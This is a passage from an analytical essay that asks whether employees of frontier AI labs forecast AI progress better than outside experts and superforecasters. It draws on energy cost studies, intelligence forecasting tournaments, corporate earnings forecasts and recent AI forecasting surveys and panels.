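Reviews of other past technology forecasts, though, often find that experts were seriously overconfident, with too many of the actual values falling outside the ranges they gave (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*).

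Wind power specialists surveyed in 2015 underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares their forecasts with actual costs. The specialists had given a middle forecast and a low-cost forecast, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall below the low one. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%, more than the median expert expected even in the low-cost forecast. The cost of offshore wind power fell by 28% to 49%, also far more than the experts had predicted.

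The experts had correctly named larger turbines as the main source of savings, but the turbines grew faster than they expected. By 2019, with less than a third of the forecast period gone, 44% to 48% of the increase in average capacity they had forecast for 2030 had already happened. Cheap finance and steel explain only a little of the error.

Wiser and colleagues also checked what the more accurate experts had in common. For onshore wind, they tended to know whole systems rather than single components, and to know several regions. For offshore wind, they tended to belong to a group the researchers had classed as leading experts. Accuracy was not statistically related to the type of organisation they worked for. This is the closest the energy research comes to testing whether an employer makes someone a better forecaster. However, the study did not compare one leading company's staff with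 everyone else, so it can't rule out a smaller advantage from working at such a company.

More optimistic experts also scored better, but this isn't good evidence of skill. Costs fell faster than nearly everyone expected, so optimists were almost bound to score better. Optimists about AI have benefited in the same way whenever progress was faster than most people expected.

Extending the historical trend would have predicted onshore wind costs no better than the experts did. For offshore wind it would probably have done worse, because some studies showed costs rising between 2000 and 2014. The experts foresaw that costs would start to fall, although they badly underestimated how fast. Specialists may be most useful when they know of a reason for a trend to change, as some OpenAI staff did before the release of o1.

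Specialists also seem better at describing a technology than at predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be adapted for customers, then used records of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers already knew those costs when they ran the check, so it is weaker evidence than a real forecast. But it suggests asking AI insiders what limits today's models and leaving the forecast to someone with good data on past progress.

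### Did outsiders beat analysts with classified information?

Intelligence analysts, like employees of an AI lab, can read things the public can't. According to a popular claim, superforecasters still beat them by 30%. If that were true, secret information would seem to help forecasters very little.

The claim goes back at least to a November 2013 Washington Post column in which David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in a government project had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. The project was a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams answered hundreds of questions, generally about world events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team,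 the Good Judgment Project.

Analysts were meanwhile betting on many of the same events in an internal prediction market, where they could use classified information. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, with an average Brier score of about 0.15, against about 0.23 for the analysts' market (lower is better). These scores are probably on Brier's original scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Ignatius can't have had the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared.

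The winning method was a formula for combining forecasts, called All Surveys Logit. It took recent answers from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise or promising psychological test results. It then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. One common way to do this turns a probability $p$ into

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

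With $a = 2$, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. The reasoning is that people who lean the same way for different reasons have more evidence together than any one of them has alone, so their average is too cautious.

Leech and Yagudin argue that this method accounts for part of the 34.7%. The analysts' forecasts came from a market with apparently little trading, and nobody combined them in the same way. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison:

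| Good Judgment Project forecast | Accuracy against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best combined forecast | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |

Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, which tends to make that method look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the best one.

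Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, responded through two of its managers, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They agreed that no data exist on whether individual superforecasters beat individual analysts, and that the study had no forecast from superforecasters alone. But they noted that superforecasters had their own prediction market the following year. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit, the method that had beaten the analysts' market the year before. By this reasoning, superforecasters trading in a market would probably have beaten analysts trading in one.

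This is a reasonable but indirect answer to the complaint about methods. It combines results from two years with different questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't show that they were equally good.

The analysts may also not have been experts on the questions they answered. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Leech accepted that the comparison was weak evidence for or against experts.

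Ruhl also raised the secrecy heuristic, a tendency to trust information more because it is secret. An analyst may give an intercepted message more weight than a newspaper report of the same quality. Similarly, a lab employee might take an impressive internal result more seriously than a published one just because few people have seen it.

For deciding how much to trust insiders, the similar accuracy of the two markets matters more than the 34.7%. The analysts had no clear advantage despite their access to classified information, even though most of the questions were less than a year away, when private information ought to help most. The comparison can't show why. The classified information may have had little bearing on the questions, or it may have helped while thin trading and weaker incentives made the analysts' market less accurate.

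Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of experts with a crowd of forecasters, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%. Leech and Yagudin thought expertise might help more in machine learning than in other subjects, but they were only 40% confident of this. Tournaments on AI questions have since made it possible to check.

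### Company managers and outside analysts

A company's managers know its orders, costs and plans. The financial analysts who follow it from outside know less about the company, but they study many others and watch the wider economy. In 2012 the accounting researchers Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, for example when a company had unusually large stocks of unsold goods or was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved closely with economy-wide factors such as national output or energy costs.

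Both results can hold at once. Suppose surprises inside the company typically throw a manager's forecast off by 2 points and surprises in the economy throw it off by 6, while the analyst's figures are 5 and 4. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 6.3 points for the manager and 6.4 for the analyst.

| Type of company | Manager's typical error | Analyst's typical error |
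|---|---|---|
| The economy has no effect on earnings | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The economy has an average effect | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| The economy has twice the average effect | 12.2 | 9.4 |

The manager knows more about the company in every row. Her forecast is better in the first, about equal in the second and worse in the third.

Executives also tend to be overconfident. In 2013 Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey published ten years of surveys in which senior finance executives forecast the return on the US stock market. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but it fell within them only 36% of the time. Even an executive who couldn't predict the market well could have been well calibrated by giving much wider ranges. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own company's prospects.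 Inside knowledge may therefore improve an executive's best guess without making her stated confidence reliable.

### Which of these forecasters is most like a lab employee?

A lab employee predicting her own company's next model is most like the company manager. She knows about decisions that outsiders can only guess at, so she should usually forecast better than they do. When the question is about AI across all companies, or AI's effect on the economy, she is more like the manager of a company whose earnings follow the business cycle, and a well-informed outsider may match or beat her.

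But a few companies build the most capable models, so a single lab's decisions can influence the whole field more than any ordinary manufacturer influences national output. If an employee's lab is about to set the record that everyone else is trying to predict, knowing about her own company helps her a lot in forecasting the field. It helps less in forecasting computer chip supplies, electricity, regulation or customers.

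Both the intelligence analysts and the lab employee have secret information and may overrate it. But the analysts' information was about what other governments might do, while hers is about work that she and her colleagues are doing, and she can sometimes run an experiment to settle a doubt. The analysts' failure to gain a clear advantage is therefore a stronger reason to doubt her predictions about rival labs than her predictions about her own lab.

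The closest match to a lab employee forecasting long-range AI progress is the wind specialist who understood turbines but misjudged how fast they would improve. The comparison weakens if AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves AI, because the energy studies did not test how accurate experts or trend lines are for a technology that speeds up its own development.

Tetlock's political experts are the better comparison when a lab employee predicts how society will respond to AI. They tended to expect too much change, whereas the energy experts expected too little. An engineer might predict that models will pass a difficult test by 2028 and that a tenth of office jobs will disappear within a year after that. Going by these two records, she is more likely to underestimate how soon models will pass the test and to overestimate how quickly the jobs will disappear.

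## Have AI specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than generalists?

The largest direct comparison of AI specialists and skilled generalists began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on one of these threats. They discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

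By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On those, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own subject were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be chance.

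On AI, though, the experts did better. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, so higher is better.

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
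| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But they also underestimated progress, putting the odds against the Olympiad result at more than ten to one.

### Why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the total

AI was only one of several subjects, so a lead on the few AI questions may not show up in an average over all of them. If specialists scored half a point better on each of four AI questions and 0.06 points worse on each of the other 34, the two groups' totals would be almost equal.

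Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

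In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, but this made them more accurate only in AI. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI, as they were for wind power in the energy studies. The four AI outcomes can't show which explanation is right, because they all depended on language models improving faster than expected, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

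The tournament also had few AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its forecasts of AI risk with the institute, counted 29 or 30 of them on those questions, compared with more than 80 superforecasters. The experts willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction may also take rapid AI progress more seriously than the average AI researcher.

A separate contest had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, who took part through the forecasting company Hypermind, underestimated it most. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts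 were still too low.

But the best-calibrated forecasts in Steinhardt's contest came from Steinhardt, who drew on his knowledge of machine learning, and from the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone. That crowd is hard to classify as specialist or generalist. Its success suggests that the Hypermind group's errors were not due only to their being generalists.

### Trend lines, crowds and the public

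Both groups in the 2022 tournament beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Some mixture of subject knowledge, forecasting practice and effort clearly helps, but the typical participant still didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, such as an attack, that did not happen, and others asked about quantities that change slowly. A person who gives each unlikely event a 5% chance loses a little accuracy every time the event doesn't happen, while a rule that predicts no change loses accuracy only when one does. The rules' success was measured across all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result.

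The participants seem to have expected the trends behind recent AI progress to slow down. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth. Epoch estimated that spending on training would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. The "experts" here include specialists in subjects other than AI. After three years, spending would be about 1.7 times its starting level at the experts' highest rate, and 2.4 to 7 times at Epoch's rates.

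Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch's range implied. In that range, a given amount of computing power would become 1.6 to 4.5 times as effective each year. The experts' range was 1.4 to 1.7 times, and the superforecasters' was 1.2 to 1.6. Someone who expects both inputs to grow slowly will naturally expect low test scores. The experts expected slightly faster improvement in algorithms than the superforecasters did, which fits the experts' smaller errors on the benchmarks.

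Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between specialists and generalists. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, several times the gap between the two groups. This is a good reason to start with the median of a mixed crowd rather than one lab scientist's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat a rule of predicting no change, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

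Forecasters in a crowd can still share the same errors. Open Philanthropy (2023) had funded a set of AI questions on Metaculus and examined the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the crowd looked unbiased overall. Even with prize money on offer, the crowd only narrowly beat a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

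An earlier Metaculus round, in late 2019 and early 2020, combined top forecasters with AI safety experts. Their average score on questions with numerical answers was 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely scores zero. The difference is only weak evidence for mixed teams, because just 11 of the earlier round's numerical questions had resolved, and they may have been easier than the later tournament's questions.

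### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the distant future. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. They gave 12% and 2.13%, respectively, for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

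The experts expected faster progress and were closer to the truth, but the individual scores don't support trusting their view of the danger too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate participants did not consistently side with the worried or the unworried.

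One reason is that the two camps often agreed about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. When two people predict the same test scores for 2024, the actual scores can't show which of them is right about 2100. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's mind.

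Long-run risk also depends on questions that benchmarks don't cover, and someone who foresees an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics can still be wrong about all of them. The participants argued about whether an AI system would have a reason to kill people, whether it could overcome the practical difficulty of reaching everyone, and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Superforecasters were better at this, and the people who did best tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of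 time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's views.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the experts' Brier score will be 0.83 and the superforecasters' 0.98 (lower is better), both very poor. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01. Either way, this one question will provide little evidence about which group to trust.

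### Forecasts for 2025 by people close to AI

Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions before ChatGPT was released, for up to three years ahead. In a more recent survey, the AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public, asked its followers to forecast a single year, 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses, most of which came from people with some experience of AI.

About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only roughly 15% of the sample had more than five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They resemble junior lab staff in some ways, but the analysis doesn't separate people who worked at labs from anyone else.

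Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
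| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

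The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with good calibration and far above the 36% for finance executives forecasting the stock market. But only 111 to 149 people gave valid ranges for each question, and they may have been the more careful respondents. Epoch also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the share of ranges counted as containing it may be based on the lower score.

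During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. An OpenAI employee who already knew the result would have avoided the first error but might still have made the second.

Faulty tests probably explain part of the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions, so models could not easily have reached 88% by solving the problems properly. Respondents who overestimated the score may have judged the models well but trusted the benchmark too much.

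Respondents did worst on revenue, partly because the starting figure used outdated OpenAI revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was probably about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to that figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion. So an employee with the latest accounts could have removed around two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating the companies' growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year and which an employee could not have learned from the current accounts.

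The respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. Many people had doubted that models could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored.

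People who expected human-level AI soon were not clearly more or less accurate than those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had 0.059 (higher is better). If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). Someone's one-year record is therefore poor evidence for or against their timeline for human-level AI. Some people with long timelines also expect rapid gains on benchmarks, but think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing whole jobs.

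Several of the top performers study AI forecasting for a living. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher in the field, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was 41st. The report includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so the staff as a whole may have ranked lower. Still, the results suggest that people who both know AI and have practice at forecasting can beat a crowd of people who mostly know AI but lack that practice.

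The AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and stopped accepting forecasts on 25 January. It can't calculate final scores until the year ends.

### Early results from the expert panel

In the monthly panel that Murphy and colleagues set up in 2025, AI experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions, so it is a better test than the AI Digest survey, which had no separate group of generalists. Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but two give early evidence.

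In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that the final result can't be lower than that, so the experts' 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low.

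The experts' forecast was much too low, but a miss on one small test is weak evidence about how well experts understand AI progress in general. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's score of 33% therefore means it solved five, about three more than the experts' forecast of 14% implied. The reader also noted that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that at least one model had solved.

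In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would report by the end of the year.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This had already passed the public's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that it was also close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, with more than seven months left.

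The question stays open until the end of December. All three medians will probably prove too low, since they would be right only if METR found almost no further improvement. But METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure the longest time horizons of the strongest models, so the final figure may depend partly on whether it adds harder tasks. If the medians are too low, experts and superforecasters will have made nearly the same error.

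Superforecasters no longer seem more cautious about AI than experts on questions like this one. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. In Steinhardt's contest, the superforecasters were slower to learn from their mistakes. They may now have corrected for several years of underestimating AI, in which case their poor results from 2022 would be a bad guide to how accurate their next forecasts will be.

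### What became of the older surveys

Before these tournaments, researchers mostly asked AI specialists when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected published predictions in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even without the error, the similarity could not have shown which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had yet to arrive.

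The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked when AI would reach human level and when it would reach a list of narrower milestones. The researchers expected many of the narrower milestones within ten years, so others could check those forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, questioned whether AI experts could forecast well, given political experts' poor record. It answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that progress in many technologies is regular over longer periods, and that averaging many people's answers removes some of their errors.

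When those milestones were later scored, the researchers had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, but that comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers because the survey made many of them attach dates to probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Assigning those three probabilities at random would score about 0.36. Moving all the researchers' dates later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

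So the 2016 researchers had some skill and no strong tendency to predict dates that were too early or too late. By contrast, the 2022 forecasts were underestimates, made when language models had begun to improve very quickly. No group of generalists answered the same questions in 2016, so nobody can tell whether the researchers' skill came from specialist knowledge.

In surveys about more distant dates, the answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, compared two ways of asking. AI researchers who were asked for a date typically put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away. When the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the previous 20 years, they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human level, with little sign of acceleration. At a constant pace, that would leave another 180 to 380 years.

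Grace listed several explanations: Hanson's sample was small and informal, people asked directly when a project will finish tend to be too optimistic, and AI researchers might have had good reasons to expect faster progress that the question about the past didn't bring out. Progress since 2015 has been fast enough to make the answers in centuries look much worse than the answers in decades. Extrapolating from past progress, which forecasting researchers usually recommend, seems to have worked badly here, perhaps because the AI researchers had no good measure of how far they had come.

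The same problem appeared in a much larger survey in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, but the different wording moved it by 69 years.

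A year of news, including the release of ChatGPT, had also moved the specialists' collective forecast 13 years earlier, from 2060 in a similar 2022 survey to 2047. A single researcher's date for human-level AI deserves even less confidence, whether or not she works at a lab, unless she can explain why rewording the question would not have changed her answer.

### Nobody has scored lab employees separately

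No published dataset seems to include separate accuracy scores for frontier lab employees, so this section relies on evidence about AI specialists in general. That evidence could lead us to underestimate lab employees' accuracy, because they have private information that other specialists lack, or to overestimate it, because they have financial interests and colleagues who share their views.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing forecasters from frontier labs. Its final sample includes 27 researchers and engineers from companies that build or apply frontier models, but most of the analysis combines them with 25 policy specialists. The main questions concern the economy in 2030 and 2050, so they can't be scored for years, though a short-term part of the questionnaire may allow some earlier scoring. The participants may also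 be unusual, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts of all kinds whom the team contacted finished the survey.

The monthly panel could provide an answer sooner, since its experts include lab employees and some of its questions resolve within a year. But the Forecasting Research Institute would need to publish the lab employees' scores separately from those of professors and other experts.

Such a test would also need enough participants. The economic survey's final sample had 27 lab employees and 38 superforecasters. With groups of that size, and the same spread of scores in each, the groups' averages would have to differ by at least about half a standard deviation to stand out from chance. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.18 standard deviations between the groups in the 2022 tournament would take roughly 240 people per group.

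## Do lab employees predict a different future from other experts?

If lab employees know things that should change a forecast of AI, their forecasts should differ from those of experts who don't know them. Researchers can check this before the outcomes are known by asking both groups the same questions. A difference would not show which group is right, but if the groups agree, working at a lab probably does little to change what people expect.

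### Industry staff forecast much like professors

The largest comparison comes from a monthly panel that Murphy and colleagues launched in June 2025 and plan to run for at least three years. Each month the experts answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. They earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. When a question asks for a quantity, they usually give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer.

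The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys fall into four groups:

| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 119 | Mostly researchers at think tanks and similar institutes |
| Computer science | 76 | More than half are professors |
| AI industry | 76 | Staff of AI companies, including some frontier labs |
| Economics | 68 | About four in five are professors |

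Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups on 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. One question was what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. Many questions covered several years or required several estimates, so there were 68 forecasts to compare. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast made 408 comparisons.

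For each of the 408 comparisons, the researchers tested whether the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would easily produce. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 comparisons should have looked significant even if all four groups held identical views. The researchers found 32, or 7.8%.

The team describes this as similar to what chance would produce. Thirty-two is noticeably more than 20, but the comparisons are not independent. Someone who gives a high figure for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too, so one chance difference between groups can produce several significant results.

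Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups. A quarter of all the experts thought generative AI would assist with 9% or less of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter thought 30% or more. Knowing an expert's profession would barely help you guess which quarter they were in.

The panel was large enough to detect some differences between groups. It included only 60 superforecasters, but their answers differed significantly from the experts' on about 30% of the 68 forecasts, and they usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. The four expert groups did not differ from one another in a similar way, which counts against the common belief that AI company staff are unusually optimistic and economists unusually sceptical.

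### Few of the industry staff work at frontier labs

Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is best known for chips rather than models. Another 21 worked for other leading or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to major language models. The remaining 35 were mostly classed as industry experts for other reasons. For example, the researchers might have found someone through a well-cited paper and then learned that she now worked for a company.

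A real difference between lab staff and everyone else could easily be hard to see in such a mixed group. Suppose a lab employee gives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen outside expert 75% of the time, which would be a large difference. If the other 56 industry experts forecast like the outside experts, a randomly chosen member of the whole industry group would forecast higher than an outside expert only about 57% of the time.

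By a rough calculation, comparing the 76 industry experts with the 76 computer scientists would then give a significant result only about 30% of the time. Comparing the 20 employees of the five companies directly with the 263 experts outside industry would detect the same difference more than 90% of the time. The published comparison of the four groups is therefore good evidence about the AI industry as a whole but weak evidence about frontier labs.

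Industry staff were also the least likely to take part. Of the 1,640 on the full recruitment list, 57 (3.5%) joined, compared with about 8.5% of computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy specialists. The industry group later grew to 76, partly because the researchers reclassified people by their current employer. Employees of the labs behind the largest models made up 18% of the people first invited but 8% of those who responded.

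Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the lab staff who did respond, and their main results hardly changed. But the tests comparing the four groups used unweighted answers. Weighting also can't show what the people who declined would have said. If the employees who expect the fastest progress were too busy to respond, the weighted results would still understate how fast lab staff expect progress to be.

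The missing employees may not expect faster progress than those who answered. Some may have declined because they find grand forecasts about AI silly. Across the whole expert panel, people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. The researchers also counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or threats to human survival in this group, so the panel may have attracted people who take very powerful AI seriously. Giving the group less weight made no meaningful difference either.

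### What "a 23% chance" of rapid progress means

The median expert seems to expect much slower progress than the people who run the labs. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, although one leader they quote, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. The panel's questions did not use these terms, so the researchers compared the two groups mainly through a question about three scenarios for 2030.

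In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The "moderate" scenario lies between them. According to the paper's summary, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

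However, in the question as the paper quotes it, respondents estimated what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. That expected share of votes is not the same as the scenario's probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% for "rapid", because she expects that share of her fellow panelists to judge the same progress to be rapid.

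Let $p$ be the probability an expert gives to a world that really fits the rapid scenario. Let $a$ be the share of panelists she thinks would choose "rapid" in that world, and $b$ the share she thinks would choose it in any other world. Her expected share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

The same answer can come from quite different beliefs about AI. Suppose she answers $s = 23\%$. If she thinks 80% of the panel would recognise a rapid world and 15% would mistake a slower world for a rapid one, her probability of a rapid world is about 12%. If she expects 60% and 5% instead, it is about 33%.

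Many experts may have ignored the distinction and entered their own probability. The panel considered slow, moderate and rapid progress again in February 2026, in a shortened version of a survey that treats the answers as probabilities. The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, the same as in 2025. This suggests the wording made little difference, but AI had advanced in the meantime, so a change in opinion could have hidden an effect of the wording.

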